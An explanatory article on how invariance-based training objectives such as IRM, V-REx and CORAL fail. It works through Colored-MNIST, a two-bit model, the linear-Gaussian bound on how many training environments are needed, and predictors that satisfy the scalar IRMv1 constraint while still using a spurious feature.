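# How invariance-based learning objectives fail in nonlinear and overparameterized models

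## What are invariance objectives, and what would it mean for one to fail?

Invariance objectives are rules for training a machine-learning model on data from several sources, meant to make the model rely on patterns that hold in all of them and ignore patterns that hold only in some. They are part of research on out-of-distribution generalization, which is how a model performs on data unlike its training data. The best known is invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) as a replacement for ordinary training.

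Ordinary training adjusts a model to make its average loss small on a set of inputs paired with their correct labels, where the loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is. This is called empirical risk minimization (ERM), "risk" being another word for average loss. ERM works well when future examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, but otherwise a model's small training loss guarantees very little about its predictions on them.

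Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) reported in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* that image classifiers recognize cows on alpine pastures but miss or misclassify cows on a beach. Arjovsky and colleagues built a thought experiment on this, in which most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can get nearly all of these pictures right by labelling green ones "cow" and beige ones "camel", and ERM does not penalize that rule. Now suppose the photographs come from two countries, and that cows stand on grass 80% of the time in one and 90% of the time in the other. Each country is an *environment*, meaning one of several distributions over inputs and labels that supply training or test examples. The background is a *spurious feature* because it predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label changes between environments. The shape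 of the animal is an *invariant feature* because its relation to the label is the same in every environment. Practitioners usually pool and shuffle such data, which removes the information needed to distinguish the two kinds of feature.

What one wants is a predictor $f$ that does well wherever people may use it, beaches included. Write $R^e(f)$ for the average loss of $f$ in environment $e$, $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ for the set of training environments, and $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ for the larger set of environments that the predictor may meet. The *out-of-distribution risk* is the worst case:

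$$R^{OOD}(f)=\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{all}}R^e(f).$$

ERM minimizes $\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}}R^e(f)$ instead. The background rule has a low loss in both countries and a very high one on the beach, so its ERM objective is low but its $R^{OOD}$ is high. Nobody can compute $R^{OOD}$ during training, since $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ contains environments that no one has sampled. An invariance objective is a computable substitute, and it fails when its solution still has a high out-of-distribution risk. The usual benchmark is what Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, call the optimal invariant predictor, which uses all of the invariant features and no others, with the best classifier on top. The definition requires all of the invariant features because a predictor that ignores its input is also invariant, but useless.

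### From the exact constraint to the practical penalty

*Exact IRM* splits the predictor into a representation $\varphi$, which turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns features into a prediction. The whole predictor is $w\circ\varphi$, first $\varphi$ and then $w$. Training solves

$$\min_{\varphi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}}R^e(w\circ\varphi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\varphi)\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}.$$

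Here $\bar w$ ranges over every possible classifier, and $\arg\min$ denotes those with the lowest risk, so the same classifier has to be optimal in every training environment. To see why this should remove the background, suppose the two animals are equally common and camels stand on sand as often as cows stand on grass. A green background then means "cow" with probability 0.8 in one country and 0.9 in the other. No single classifier that sees only the background can be optimal in both, so $\varphi$ has to discard the background.

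For the two most common losses, squared error and cross-entropy, the constraint means that the expected label given $\varphi(X)=h$ is the same in every environment where the feature value $h$ occurs. It therefore places no restriction on feature values that occur in only one environment.

Solving exact IRM directly is impractical because every constraint contains its own optimization over all classifiers. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore simplified it in steps. They considered penalizing the distance between $w$ and each environment's best classifier. But when $\varphi$ shrinks a spurious feature to nearly zero, the best classifier uses a very large coefficient to recover it, so the penalty jumps at the solution training should reach. Penalizing the gradient of the risk with respect to the classifier avoids this jump. They also noticed that $w$ can be fixed in advance, since $\varphi$ can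 absorb any invertible change to it, and proved that fixing $w$ to the number 1 is enough when the representation and classifier are both linear.

The result is *scalar IRM*, in which $\varphi$ outputs a single number, the prediction itself, and $w$ is a number that multiplies it:

$$\min_{\varphi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}}R^e(\varphi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\varphi)=0\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}.$$

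The symbol $\nabla_{w|w=1}$ is the derivative with respect to $w$, taken at $w=1$. With a convex loss, the constraint holds when no rescaling of the predictions, up or down, would lower the loss in any training environment. In practice people use a softened version, with the *IRMv1 penalty* in place of the constraint:

$$\min_{\varphi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}}\Big[R^e(\varphi)+\lambda\,\big|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\varphi)\big|^2\Big].$$

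The weight $\lambda\ge 0$ sets the balance. At $\lambda=0$ this is ERM, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit it approaches scalar IRM.

The scalar constraint is much weaker than exact IRM. With squared loss, it reduces to $\mathbb{E}[\varphi(X)^2]=\mathbb{E}[Y\varphi(X)]$, which is one equation per environment, whereas exact IRM requires the conditional mean of $Y$ to agree at every feature value that environments share.

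Other invariance objectives have the same aim but use different penalties. V-REx, introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020), adds the variance of the training risks to the loss, which pushes the model towards equal performance in every environment. CORAL and MMD penalize differences between environments in the distribution of the features. *Simple Domain Generalization Methods are Strong Baselines for Open Domain Generalization* (2023) formulates CORAL as comparing the covariance matrices of each pair of environments, and MMD as using a general distance between distributions. Matching feature distributions is a different requirement from IRM's. For example, if cows are more common in one country than in another, any feature that detects cows will also be more common there, and the penalty will count against it.

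### A case where the method works

The standard test is Colored-MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from MNIST, a collection of grey images of handwritten digits. They gave digits 0 to 4 one label and digits 5 to 9 the other, then flipped each label with probability 0.25, so even a model that recognises every digit can predict only 75% of the labels from the digits alone. They then coloured each image red or green to match its label, but used the other label's colour with probability 0.2 in one training environment and 0.1 in the other. Colour therefore predicts the label better than the digit does in training. This correlation is spurious, and it reverses in the test environment, where the probability of a mismatched colour is 0.9.

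A network trained with ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. A network trained with the IRMv1 penalty reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A network given only grey images reached 73.0% in the test environment, so the IRMv1 network came fairly close to ignoring colour.

The comparison somewhat unfairly favored IRMv1. As Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Arjovsky and colleagues chose the IRMv1 settings by accuracy in the test environment and the ERM settings arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues drew settings at random for both methods, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss. But selecting a network by its training objective alone would have produced one notably worse than a predictor that always outputs zero.

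Kamath and colleagues reduced the task to two bits so that they could study it without a neural network. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The digit bit $X_1$ is a copy of $Y$, flipped with probability $\alpha$. The colour bit $X_2$ is another copy, flipped with probability $\beta_e$. An environment is a pair $(\alpha,\beta_e)$. Since $\alpha$ is the same in every environment, $X_1$ is the invariant feature, and $X_2$ is spurious because $\beta_e$ varies. There are only four possible inputs, so one can work everything out by hand.

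Colored-MNIST has $\alpha=0.25$, training environments with $\beta=0.1$ and $\beta=0.2$, and a test environment with $\beta=0.9$. A representation $\varphi$ that keeps only colour violates the exact constraint, because the expected label given $X_2=+1$ is $1-2\beta$, which is 0.8 in one training environment and 0.6 in the other. Keeping both bits also violates it. When both are $+1$, the expected label is about 0.93 in the first environment and 0.85 in the second. Keeping only the digit bit satisfies the constraint, since the expected label given $X_1=+1$ is $1-2\alpha=0.5$ in both. Kamath and colleagues proved that only two predictors satisfy the exact constraint, $f(X)=0.5\,X_1$ and the predictor that always outputs zero. The first has the lower training loss, so it is the solution of exact IRM, and here also of scalar IRM.

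ERM pools the two environments, which is the same as training at $\beta=0.15$. Its predictor outputs 0.889 when both bits are $+1$, and $-0.308$ when the digit bit is $+1$ and the colour bit is $-1$. Flipping both bits flips the sign of the output, so the output always has the same sign as the colour bit. The three predictors compare as follows under squared loss, with the factor ½ that Kamath and colleagues use.

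| Predictor | Average training loss | Test loss ($\beta=0.9$) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.218 | 0.985 |
| Invariant, $0.5\,X_1$ | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Always zero | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The ERM predictor gets the sign wrong 90% of the time at test and does worse than making no prediction. The invariant predictor has a higher training loss than the ERM predictor, but its loss does not rise when the correlation between colour and label reverses.

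The IRMv1 penalty distinguishes the two predictors, but only weakly. For the ERM predictor, the derivative in the penalty is about $-0.042$ in the environment with $\beta=0.1$, where colour is more reliable and larger outputs would lower the loss, and about $+0.042$ in the other environment, where smaller outputs would lower it. For the invariant predictor, the derivative is zero in both. The squares of the ERM predictor's derivatives sum to 0.0036, while its summed training loss is 0.314 lower than the invariant predictor's. The IRMv1 objective therefore ranks the invariant predictor above the ERM predictor only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 87, and a practitioner with a real dataset would not have this calculation to guide the choice of $\lambda$.

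### Four ways to fail

In *Against All Likelihood* (2026), Lopez-Paz, who proposed IRM with three coauthors, judged that there was limited evidence that it is better than ERM. He called the problem "doubly underspecified" because training data cover only some of the environments and only finitely many examples from each. People still use IRM, and *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), for example, applies it to make text classifiers less dependent on shortcuts. Its success there depends on the assumption that the spurious correlations vary across the training environments.

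A poor test result can come from several quite different faults, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

**A bad predictor can satisfy the constraint.** Every predictor that satisfies the exact constraint also satisfies the scalar one, but some predictors satisfy only the scalar one. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether a non-invariant predictor could score well on both the loss and the penalty. Kamath and colleagues found one in the two-bit model by lowering $\alpha$ to 0.1. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) proves that when training environments closely resemble one another and spurious features give a low enough loss in them, the IRMv1 penalty can be small in training but large at test. Even exact IRM places no constraint on feature values that occur in only one environment, so some guarantees have to assume support overlap,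 which means that feature values met at test time also occurred in training.

**The objective can select the wrong invariant predictor.** When several predictors are fully invariant, IRM selects the one with the lowest training loss. But an invariant predictor's loss can still vary between environments, because invariance fixes the relation between a feature and the label, not how often each feature value occurs. Kamath and colleagues constructed a case with two invariant features in which the one that performs better in every training environment has the higher out-of-distribution risk. Neither feature is spurious, so a stricter test for spurious features would not catch the error.

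**The penalty on the training data misrepresents the distribution.** The formulas above use true averages, which a finite sample only approximates, so the measured penalty can be too high or too low. Sampling noise makes every correlation differ slightly between environments, so even the invariant predictor violates an exact constraint. The penalty can also be near zero by chance. In the experiments of *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), IRMv1 with too few examples per environment drove its penalty close to zero without finding an invariant predictor. A network large enough to fit every training label exactly is an extreme case, because once it does, its measured derivative under squared loss is zero whichever features it uses. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume infinite data to separate this problem from flaws in the objective.

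Even if an invariance objective has the right minimum, training may never reach it. Arjovsky and colleagues showed that with linear predictors and squared loss, the solutions to each environment's constraint form the surface of an ellipsoid. These surfaces intersect in several disconnected pieces, one of which contains the zero predictor, so the solution training finds can depend on where it starts. Even in the two-bit model, Kamath and colleagues found that standard optimizers sometimes stopped at local minima of IRMv1, so they listed the candidate solutions explicitly.

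In *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022) traced much of the trouble in deep networks to a conflict between the two terms of IRMv1, in which the direction that lowers the average loss often raises the penalty. The usual weighted sum of the terms cannot reach some of the possible compromises at any value of $\lambda$, and reaching the rest requires careful tuning of $\lambda$ and of how long the network trains with ERM before the penalty starts. They found a different fault in a failing two-bit case. The invariant predictor and a competitor that uses colour both had a penalty of zero, and the competitor had the lower average loss. Minimizing those two terms could therefore never lead to the invariant predictor, however careful the optimizer, because the constraint did not rule out the competitor.

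A larger $\lambda$ is not reliably safer either. In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang, He and Cui (2026) tracked how small models changed as the penalty grew. Versions of CORAL and MMD removed the spurious feature entirely at a finite penalty strength, and V-REx shrank it gradually. Under IRM, reliance on the spurious feature changed non-monotonically, so a stronger penalty did not always reduce it.

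## How many environments does a linear model need?

In the two-bit model, two environments are enough for exact IRM to discard the single spurious feature. Real inputs contain many spurious features, and a representation can combine several of them so that their changes between environments cancel out. The combination then has the same relation to the label in every training environment, but not in a new one. Rosenfeld and colleagues worked out how many environments are needed to rule this out when everything is linear. They assumed unlimited data and an optimizer that finds the true minimum, so only the objective and the number of environments could cause a failure.

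### The linear-Gaussian model

Each example in their model starts with a label $y$, which is $+1$ with probability $\eta$ and $-1$ otherwise. The label shifts the averages of two groups of features, which also contain Gaussian (bell-curve) noise:

$$z_{inv}\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_{inv},\ \sigma_{inv}^2 I),\qquad z_{sp}\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The vector $z_{inv}$ holds the $d_{inv}$ invariant features and $z_{sp}$ holds the $d_s$ spurious ones. Within each group, the noise is independent and has the same variance for every feature. The mean and variance of the invariant group never change, whereas the spurious group's parameters, $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$, depend on the environment $e$ and can take any value in a new one. The learner sees only an input $x$ that mixes all the features, just as a pixel can depend on both the animal and the background. Here the mixing is linear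 and loses no information, so a linear representation can undo it, and the analysis can treat the features as visible.

For Gaussian features like these, the log-odds of the label in environment $e$ are

$$\log\frac{P_e(y=1\mid z)}{P_e(y=-1\mid z)}=\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}+\frac{2\mu_{inv}}{\sigma_{inv}^2}\cdot z_{inv}+\frac{2\mu_e}{\sigma_e^2}\cdot z_{sp}.$$

The best weight on each feature is twice its mean divided by its variance. The weights on the invariant features are the same in every environment $e$, but the weights on the spurious features vary. The optimal invariant predictor drops only the spurious features.

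The log-odds stay linear for any linear representation of the features, so no classifier does better than the best linear one. The failures below are therefore failures of exact IRM and are not caused by replacing the classifier with a single number.

### The threshold theorem

Let $E$ be the number of training environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that if $E>d_s$ and the environments are not degenerate (defined below), every linear representation that satisfies the exact constraint with a nonzero classifier ignores the spurious features. If $E\le d_s$ and the spurious means are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), some linear representation that uses spurious features satisfies the constraint and has lower training risk than the optimal invariant predictor. IRM's solution is therefore the optimal invariant predictor only when $E>d_s$.

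They proved the negative half by building the bad representation. One looks for a direction $p$ of length one in the space of spurious features such that

$$p\cdot\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu\quad\text{for every training environment } e,$$

with the same number $\tilde\mu$ each time. This amounts to $E$ linear equations in $d_s$ unknowns, which have a solution when $E\le d_s$ and the means are independent. Now consider the single feature $t=p\cdot z_{sp}$, the projection of the spurious features onto $p$. Given the label, its mean is $y\sigma_e^2\tilde\mu$ and its variance is $\sigma_e^2$. Twice the mean over the variance is $2\tilde\mu$, because $\sigma_e^2$ cancels, so the best weight on $t$ is the same in every training environment. The representation $(z_{inv},t)$ therefore satisfies the exact constraint. It also carries more information about the label than $z_{inv}$ alone, so its risk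 is lower.

For the positive half, suppose a representation $Az_{inv}+Bz_{sp}$, with matrices $A$ and $B$, has the same optimal classifier $w$ in every environment. Writing out the condition for optimality gives

$$\sigma_e^2BB^\top w-2B\mu_e=2A\mu_{inv}-\sigma_{inv}^2AA^\top w.$$

Nothing on the right depends on $e$, so the left side must be the same in every environment. With more than $d_s$ environments, at least one spurious mean is a weighted sum of the others. Substituting that sum into the equation leaves two fixed vectors, $BB^\top w$ and the right-hand side, related by a ratio that depends on the environment. If the ratio is not the same for all environments, both vectors must be zero. Then $B\mu_e=0$ for every $e$, and since the means span the spurious space, $B=0$.

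The argument requires two non-degeneracy conditions. No mean can be a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to one, and the ratio just mentioned must differ between at least two environments. Environments drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy both conditions with probability one.

Even below the threshold, adding training environments can reduce $\tilde\mu$, which measures how well the surviving projection predicts the label. This number is one divided by the length of the shortest vector $q$ with $q\cdot\mu_e=\sigma_e^2$ in every training environment, and each added environment imposes another equation, which cannot shorten that vector. The out-of-distribution risk does not improve as $\tilde\mu$ falls, because a test environment's mean can lie arbitrarily far in the direction $-p$, where any predictor with a positive weight on $t$ is wrong almost every time.

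### A predictor that uses no invariant feature at all

A solution could in principle beat the optimal invariant predictor by taking only a sliver of spurious information, which might be harmless. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that the dependence can be total. When the two labels are equally common, a classifier on one Gaussian feature has accuracy $F(m/s)$, where $m$ is the distance of the class mean from zero, $s$ is the standard deviation and $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The invariant features together give $F(\lVert\mu_{inv}\rVert/\sigma_{inv})$, and the projection $t$ alone gives $F(\sigma_e\tilde\mu)$. So in any environment where

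$$\sigma_e\tilde\mu>\lVert\mu_{inv}\rVert/\sigma_{inv},$$

a predictor that sees only spurious features satisfies the exact constraint and makes fewer errors than the optimal invariant predictor. (If the labels are unbalanced, there is a second, mild condition on how unbalanced they are.) In simulations with various dimensions and variances, this inequality kept holding until the number of environments was on the order of $d_s-d_{inv}$. When spurious features greatly outnumber invariant ones, that is most of the way to the threshold.

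The predictor that minimizes IRM's objective would still use the invariant features, since adding them lowers the risk further. But a zero penalty and a training loss lower than any invariant predictor could reach are not evidence that the model has learned any invariant features.

### A worked example

Suppose the data have one invariant feature with mean 1 and two spurious features, all with variance 1, and the labels are equally common. The spurious means are $(3,1)$ in one training environment and $(1,3)$ in the other. There are as many environments as spurious dimensions, so the theorem predicts failure.

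Both means have the same projection onto $p=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, namely $4/\sqrt2\approx2.83$. The best weight on $t=(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ is therefore $2\times2.83\approx5.66$ in both environments, and the log-odds given the invariant feature and $t$ are

$$2z_{inv}+4z_1+4z_2.$$

When $y=1$, this score has mean $2+4\times(3+1)=18$ in the first environment and $2+4\times(1+3)=18$ in the second. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{4+16+16}=6$, so its accuracy is $F(3)$, or 99.9%, in both. In a third environment with spurious mean $(-3,1)$, the score's mean is $2+4\times(-3+1)=-6$ and its accuracy is $F(-1)$, or 15.9%. The accuracies of the other two predictors are calculated in the same way.

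| Predictor | Accuracy in both training environments | Accuracy in the third environment |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature and projection | 99.9% | 15.9% |
| Projection only | 99.8% | 7.9% |
| Invariant feature only | 84.1% | 84.1% |

In this example, exact IRM returns the same linear predictor as ERM. The pooled data from the two environments are unchanged by swapping $z_1$ and $z_2$, and logistic loss is convex, so the best linear classifier puts equal weight on both. It therefore depends on the spurious features only through $t$, and its best weights are the ones above. This ERM solution already satisfies the IRM constraint, so IRM returns it too. V-REx and penalties on feature distributions do no better, because the joint distribution of $t$ and the label is identical in the two training environments, so neither the risk nor the distribution of $t$ differs between them.

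Now train on the third environment as well. The best weight on $t$ is $5.66$ in the first two environments and $-2.83$ in the third, so the projection violates the constraint. No other direction can replace it. Because the variances are equal, the equation in $A$, $B$ and $w$ requires $B\mu_e$ to be the same in all three environments, so $B$ has to map the differences $(2,-2)$ and $(6,0)$ to zero. Those two vectors span the plane, hence $B=0$, and IRM is left with the invariant feature and its 84.1%. (Equal variances violate the theorem's condition on the ratio, which is sufficient but not necessary.)

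A third environment does not necessarily help. One with mean $(2,2)$ and variance 1 lies exactly between the first two, and the projection has the same best weight there. A hundred more environments would not help either if each had variance 1 and a mean whose coordinates add up to 4, because the best weight would still be the same. An environment with mean $(4,4)$ and variance 2 does not fit this pattern, but its larger variance exactly offsets its larger mean, so the best weight is again 5.66.

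Rosenfeld and colleagues also checked the threshold by simulation, with three invariant and six spurious features. The invariant features alone gave 71.9% accuracy, and the spurious ones allowed 99.8%. They varied the number of training environments and tested with and without the spurious means reversed. With up to six environments, IRM behaved like ERM: it did well without the reversal and failed badly with it. With seven or more, it came close to the optimal invariant predictor. In some runs it succeeded with six, perhaps because the misleading solution is then a single point that an optimizer can easily miss. Training was unstable, and IRM often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they tuned $\lambda$ and the learning rate carefully.

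### The earlier count

Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved a sufficient condition for linear regression. Suppose the input has $d$ dimensions and the learned representation has rank $r$, meaning that it retains $r$ independent directions. If the representation satisfies the constraint in more than

$$d-r+\frac dr$$

training environments, and these are diverse enough, it satisfies the constraint in all environments. Their reasoning was that each new environment removes one degree of freedom from the set of solutions. A representation of higher rank needs fewer environments.

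For a representation that keeps exactly the invariant features, with $d=d_{inv}+d_s$, the expression equals $d_s+1+d_s/d_{inv}$. In the worked example this is 5, so the theorem requires more than five environments, although three are enough. The gap grows when the input has many more dimensions than underlying features, as an image does, because $d$ is then the number of pixels and the theorem requires about as many environments as pixels. Rosenfeld and colleagues also objected that the theorem does not connect the rank $r$ to what the IRM objective selects, and that it gives no lower bound, so it leaves open what happens with fewer environments. However, the older theorem does not assume Gaussian data, and it allows the spurious features to correlate arbitrarily with the label noise.

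Arjovsky and colleagues called their count pessimistic and reported that two environments often suffice. In their synthetic regressions, with ten causal and ten spurious inputs, three training environments were enough for IRM to recover the causal weights far more accurately than ERM in most cases. This is consistent with the threshold theorem because their environments differed only in noise level, whereas the theorem lets the spurious means point in unrelated directions. The number of environments a method needs depends heavily on how the environments differ, and methods that assume more about those differences can work with fewer.

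### Methods that need fewer environments

*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) proposed two algorithms for the same linear-Gaussian model. Both find the invariant directions first and then train an ordinary ERM classifier on them.

ISR-Mean computes the mean input among the positive examples in each environment. The invariant features contribute the same amount to this mean everywhere, so the means differ between environments only along spurious directions. The algorithm finds those directions with principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which a set of points varies, and keeps the directions with no variation. Since the means from $E$ environments vary in at most $E-1$ directions, finding all $d_s$ spurious directions takes $d_s+1$ environments, as it does for IRM. Unlike IRM, ISR-Mean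 has no local minima in its computation, and its proof does not need the condition on variances. In the two original environments of the worked example, the means differ only along $(1,-1)$, so ISR-Mean cannot distinguish the direction $(1,1)$ from the invariant feature.

ISR-Cov uses covariances and needs only two environments. Among positive examples, the covariance matrix of the input is the sum of an invariant part and a spurious part multiplied by $\sigma_e^2$. Subtracting one environment's matrix from another's cancels the invariant part. If the two variances differ, the difference matrix is zero only along the invariant directions. For instance, if the spurious variance in the second environment of the worked example is 2 instead of 1, the difference matrix has diagonal entries 0, 1 and 1, and the zero corresponds to the invariant feature. IRM still fails on this data because the spurious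 direction $(1,5)/\sqrt{26}$ satisfies its equations and raises accuracy from 84.1% with the invariant feature alone to 96.9% and 99.3% in the two environments.

ISR-Cov needs fewer environments because it assumes that one change in variance affects all spurious features and no invariant one. If the variances are equal across environments, as in the original example, their difference is zero and the algorithm learns nothing. With finite data, it becomes unreliable when the variances are close, so Wang and colleagues also gave a version that combines several pairs of environments.

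On synthetic tasks with five invariant and five spurious dimensions, ISR-Mean matched the optimal invariant predictor once there were more than five environments, and ISR-Cov matched it from two onwards when the variances differed. Other experiments applied both algorithms to the last-layer features of trained networks and measured accuracy on the worst group of examples, such as waterbirds photographed on land. Refitting the last layer of ERM networks on the Waterbirds dataset raised worst-group accuracy from 62.9% to 76.1% with ISR-Mean and 82.5% with ISR-Cov, but giving more weight to the rare groups during training reached 87.7% without either algorithm. Waterbirds has just two environments, so the theorem behind ISR-Mean would cover it only if the network's features had a single spurious dimension.

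Having more than two classes can also reduce the number of environments needed. Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, noted that when the spurious features have a separate mean for each class, each of the $k$ classes provides $E-1$ differences between environments. The condition $k(E-1)\ge d_s$ is then sufficient, so about $d_s/k+1$ environments are enough. The binary model needs $d_s+1$ only because its two class means are exact opposites, so the second class repeats the information in the first. With ten classes and 90 spurious dimensions, ten environments would be enough instead of 91, provided the classes' spurious means vary independently.

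Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, reduced the number of environments needed to one proportional to $\log d_s$. They assumed that the covariance of the spurious features in each environment is an arbitrary matrix plus an independent random one, so that every spurious direction varies at random between environments. In each round, their algorithm takes a new small group of environments, finds the largest set of remaining directions whose covariance, given the label, is the same throughout the group, and discards the rest. A spurious direction may match by chance in one group, but it is unlikely to match again in the next. Each round removes at least about half of the remaining spurious dimensions, which is why the requirement is logarithmic. The algorithm must be given the number of invariant dimensions in advance.

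Chen and colleagues proved that even with random covariances, a purely spurious feature can satisfy IRM's constraint when there are at most $d_s$ environments and their means are linearly independent. For a feature $u\cdot z_{sp}$, the vectors $u$ that satisfy one environment's constraint again form an ellipsoid through the origin. For almost all covariances, $d_s$ such surfaces in $d_s$ dimensions meet in an even number of points, so they also meet at some nonzero $u$.

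In simulations with three invariant and 32 spurious features and at most 15 environments, iterative feature matching was the most accurate method, and both it and CORAL needed many fewer environments than ERM or IRM. The neural network experiments used only the algorithm's idea of matching at several layers, because its matching stage ignores labels when it chooses features and would not extract informative ones. Matching at several layers improved CORAL on a version of MNIST with added noise.

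All of these methods assume that the invariant features have a fixed distribution given the label, which IRM does not assume. Suppose the invariant feature of the worked example has mean 3 and variance 3 in the second environment. Its best weight is still $2\times3/3=2$, so it remains invariant by the definition used so far. But its variance has changed by 2, and if the spurious variance has changed by only 1, ISR-Cov keeps a spurious direction and discards the invariant feature. IRM would accept the feature because it allows the distribution to shift as long as the best weight does not, which is also why it accepts misleading projections.

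### Diversity, computation and randomly drawn environments

In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied environments that are numerous enough but nearly alike. They measured diversity in a linear-Gaussian model by adding up, over all pairs of environments, the squared difference between their spurious means along a given direction. The relevant direction is the one in which this total is smallest. In the worked example, the smallest total is 0 for the two original environments because they do not differ along $(1,1)$. Adding $(-3,1)$ raises it to about 7.7, while adding $(2.1,2.1)$ raises it to only 0.04. With unlimited data either addition removes the projection, but with finite data the second hardly helps.

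The smallest total can be positive only with at least $d_s+1$ environments, which matches the threshold. If this total is large enough, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ measures how much the spurious features' averages differ between environments, so halving the differences quadruples the data needed. A few very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

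The number of environments needed also depends on which representations the learner can use. If the learner sees the features unmixed and can only keep or drop each one, two environments are enough in the worked example, because the learner cannot form the sum $z_1+z_2$. Keeping both spurious features gives least-squares weights of $(3,1)/11$ in the first environment and $(1,3)/11$ in the second, which violates the constraint. Every other choice that includes a spurious feature also violates it. The invariant feature alone has weight ½ in both environments, so it satisfies the constraint.

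Finding the right subset can be very hard, however. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is NP-hard to decide, from the exact covariances in two environments, whether some non-empty set of variables has the same nonzero least-squares weights in both. So no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the number of variables unless P = NP. The problem remains NP-hard even when the environments determine the answer uniquely, and more data cannot help because the exact covariances are already given. Zhou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for two environments and a single invariant direction, but only by assuming that a certain sparse-recovery problem is hard. Both results concern the worst case. ISR-Cov avoids this difficulty because its assumption about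 variances reduces the search to a matrix calculation.

One can also give up protection against arbitrary environments. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) assumes that training and test environments are random draws from the same collection and that some classifier has a tolerable error rate in all of them. Its learner uses no invariance penalty and minimizes the worst error over the training environments. The number of environments it needs depends on the domain shattering dimension, which is at most of order $d\log(1/\alpha)$. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is, and $\alpha$ is how much worse than the best classifier the learner may do. For linear classifiers the VC dimension is the number of inputs plus one, so this bound also grows linearly with the number of inputs, but far fewer environments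 can be enough when they resemble one another. The guarantee covers most new draws from the collection, and an environment like $(-3,1)$ could be rare enough to fall outside it.

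## Can a predictor pass the practical penalty and still use a spurious feature?

In the linear-Gaussian model, misleading predictors disappear once there are enough environments of sufficiently different kinds. Kamath and colleagues found a failure that adding environments may not fix. It occurs because the practical penalty replaces the unrestricted classifier of exact IRM with a single number, and it occurs even in the two-bit model with unlimited data and a perfect optimizer. Their example keeps the structure of Colored-MNIST, but the digit disagrees with the label with probability $\alpha=0.1$ instead of 0.25. The colour disagrees with the label with probability $\beta=0.2$ in one training environment and 0.25 in the other. Unlike in the original Colored-MNIST, the digit is therefore the better predictor even in training.

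### Solving the scalar constraint

With squared loss, a predictor $f$ satisfies the scalar constraint in an environment when $\mathbb{E}[(f-Y)f]=0$. Reversing both bits and the label leaves the distribution unchanged, so Kamath and colleagues concentrated on odd predictors, whose output changes sign when both bits do. An odd predictor has two free values: its output $a$ when both bits are $+1$, and its output $b$ when the digit bit is $+1$ and the colour bit is $-1$. If $a=b$, the predictor ignores colour. Writing out the averages turns the constraint into

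$$(1-\alpha-\beta+2\alpha\beta)\,a^2+(\alpha+\beta-2\alpha\beta)\,b^2=(1-\alpha-\beta)\,a+(\beta-\alpha)\,b.$$

The coefficients of $a^2$ and $b^2$ are the probabilities that the two bits agree and disagree. Both sides are linear in $\beta$, so if they are equal at two values of $\beta$, they are equal at all of them. This is the same as requiring that they be equal at $\beta=\tfrac12$ and change at the same rate as $\beta$ varies:

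$$a^2+b^2=(1-2\alpha)(a+b),\qquad (1-2\alpha)(a^2-b^2)=a-b.$$

The equation on the right holds if $a=b$ or if $a+b=1/(1-2\alpha)$. When $a=b$, the equation on the left gives $a=0$ or $a=1-2\alpha$, which are the zero predictor and the invariant predictor. When $a+b=1/(1-2\alpha)$, the equation on the left gives $a^2+b^2=1$. For $\alpha=0.1$, $a$ and $b$ are then 0.956 and 0.294, in either order. Both of these predictors use colour and satisfy the scalar constraint exactly.

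Kamath and colleagues credit this closed form to Léon Bottou, one of the researchers who proposed IRM. The two colour-using solutions exist only when the line $a+b=1/(1-2\alpha)$ cuts the circle $a^2+b^2=1$ in two points, which requires $(1-2\alpha)^2>\tfrac12$, or $\alpha<0.1464$ or $\alpha>0.8536$. At $\alpha=0.1464$ the line touches the circle at $a=b=0.707$, which is the invariant predictor, and as the digit becomes more reliable the two solutions move away from it. The original Colored-MNIST has $\alpha=0.25$, so these solutions do not exist there and scalar IRM gives the right answer.

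Scalar IRM chooses the predictor with the lowest training loss among those that satisfy its constraint. In the failing case, this predictor has $a=0.956$ and $b=0.294$.

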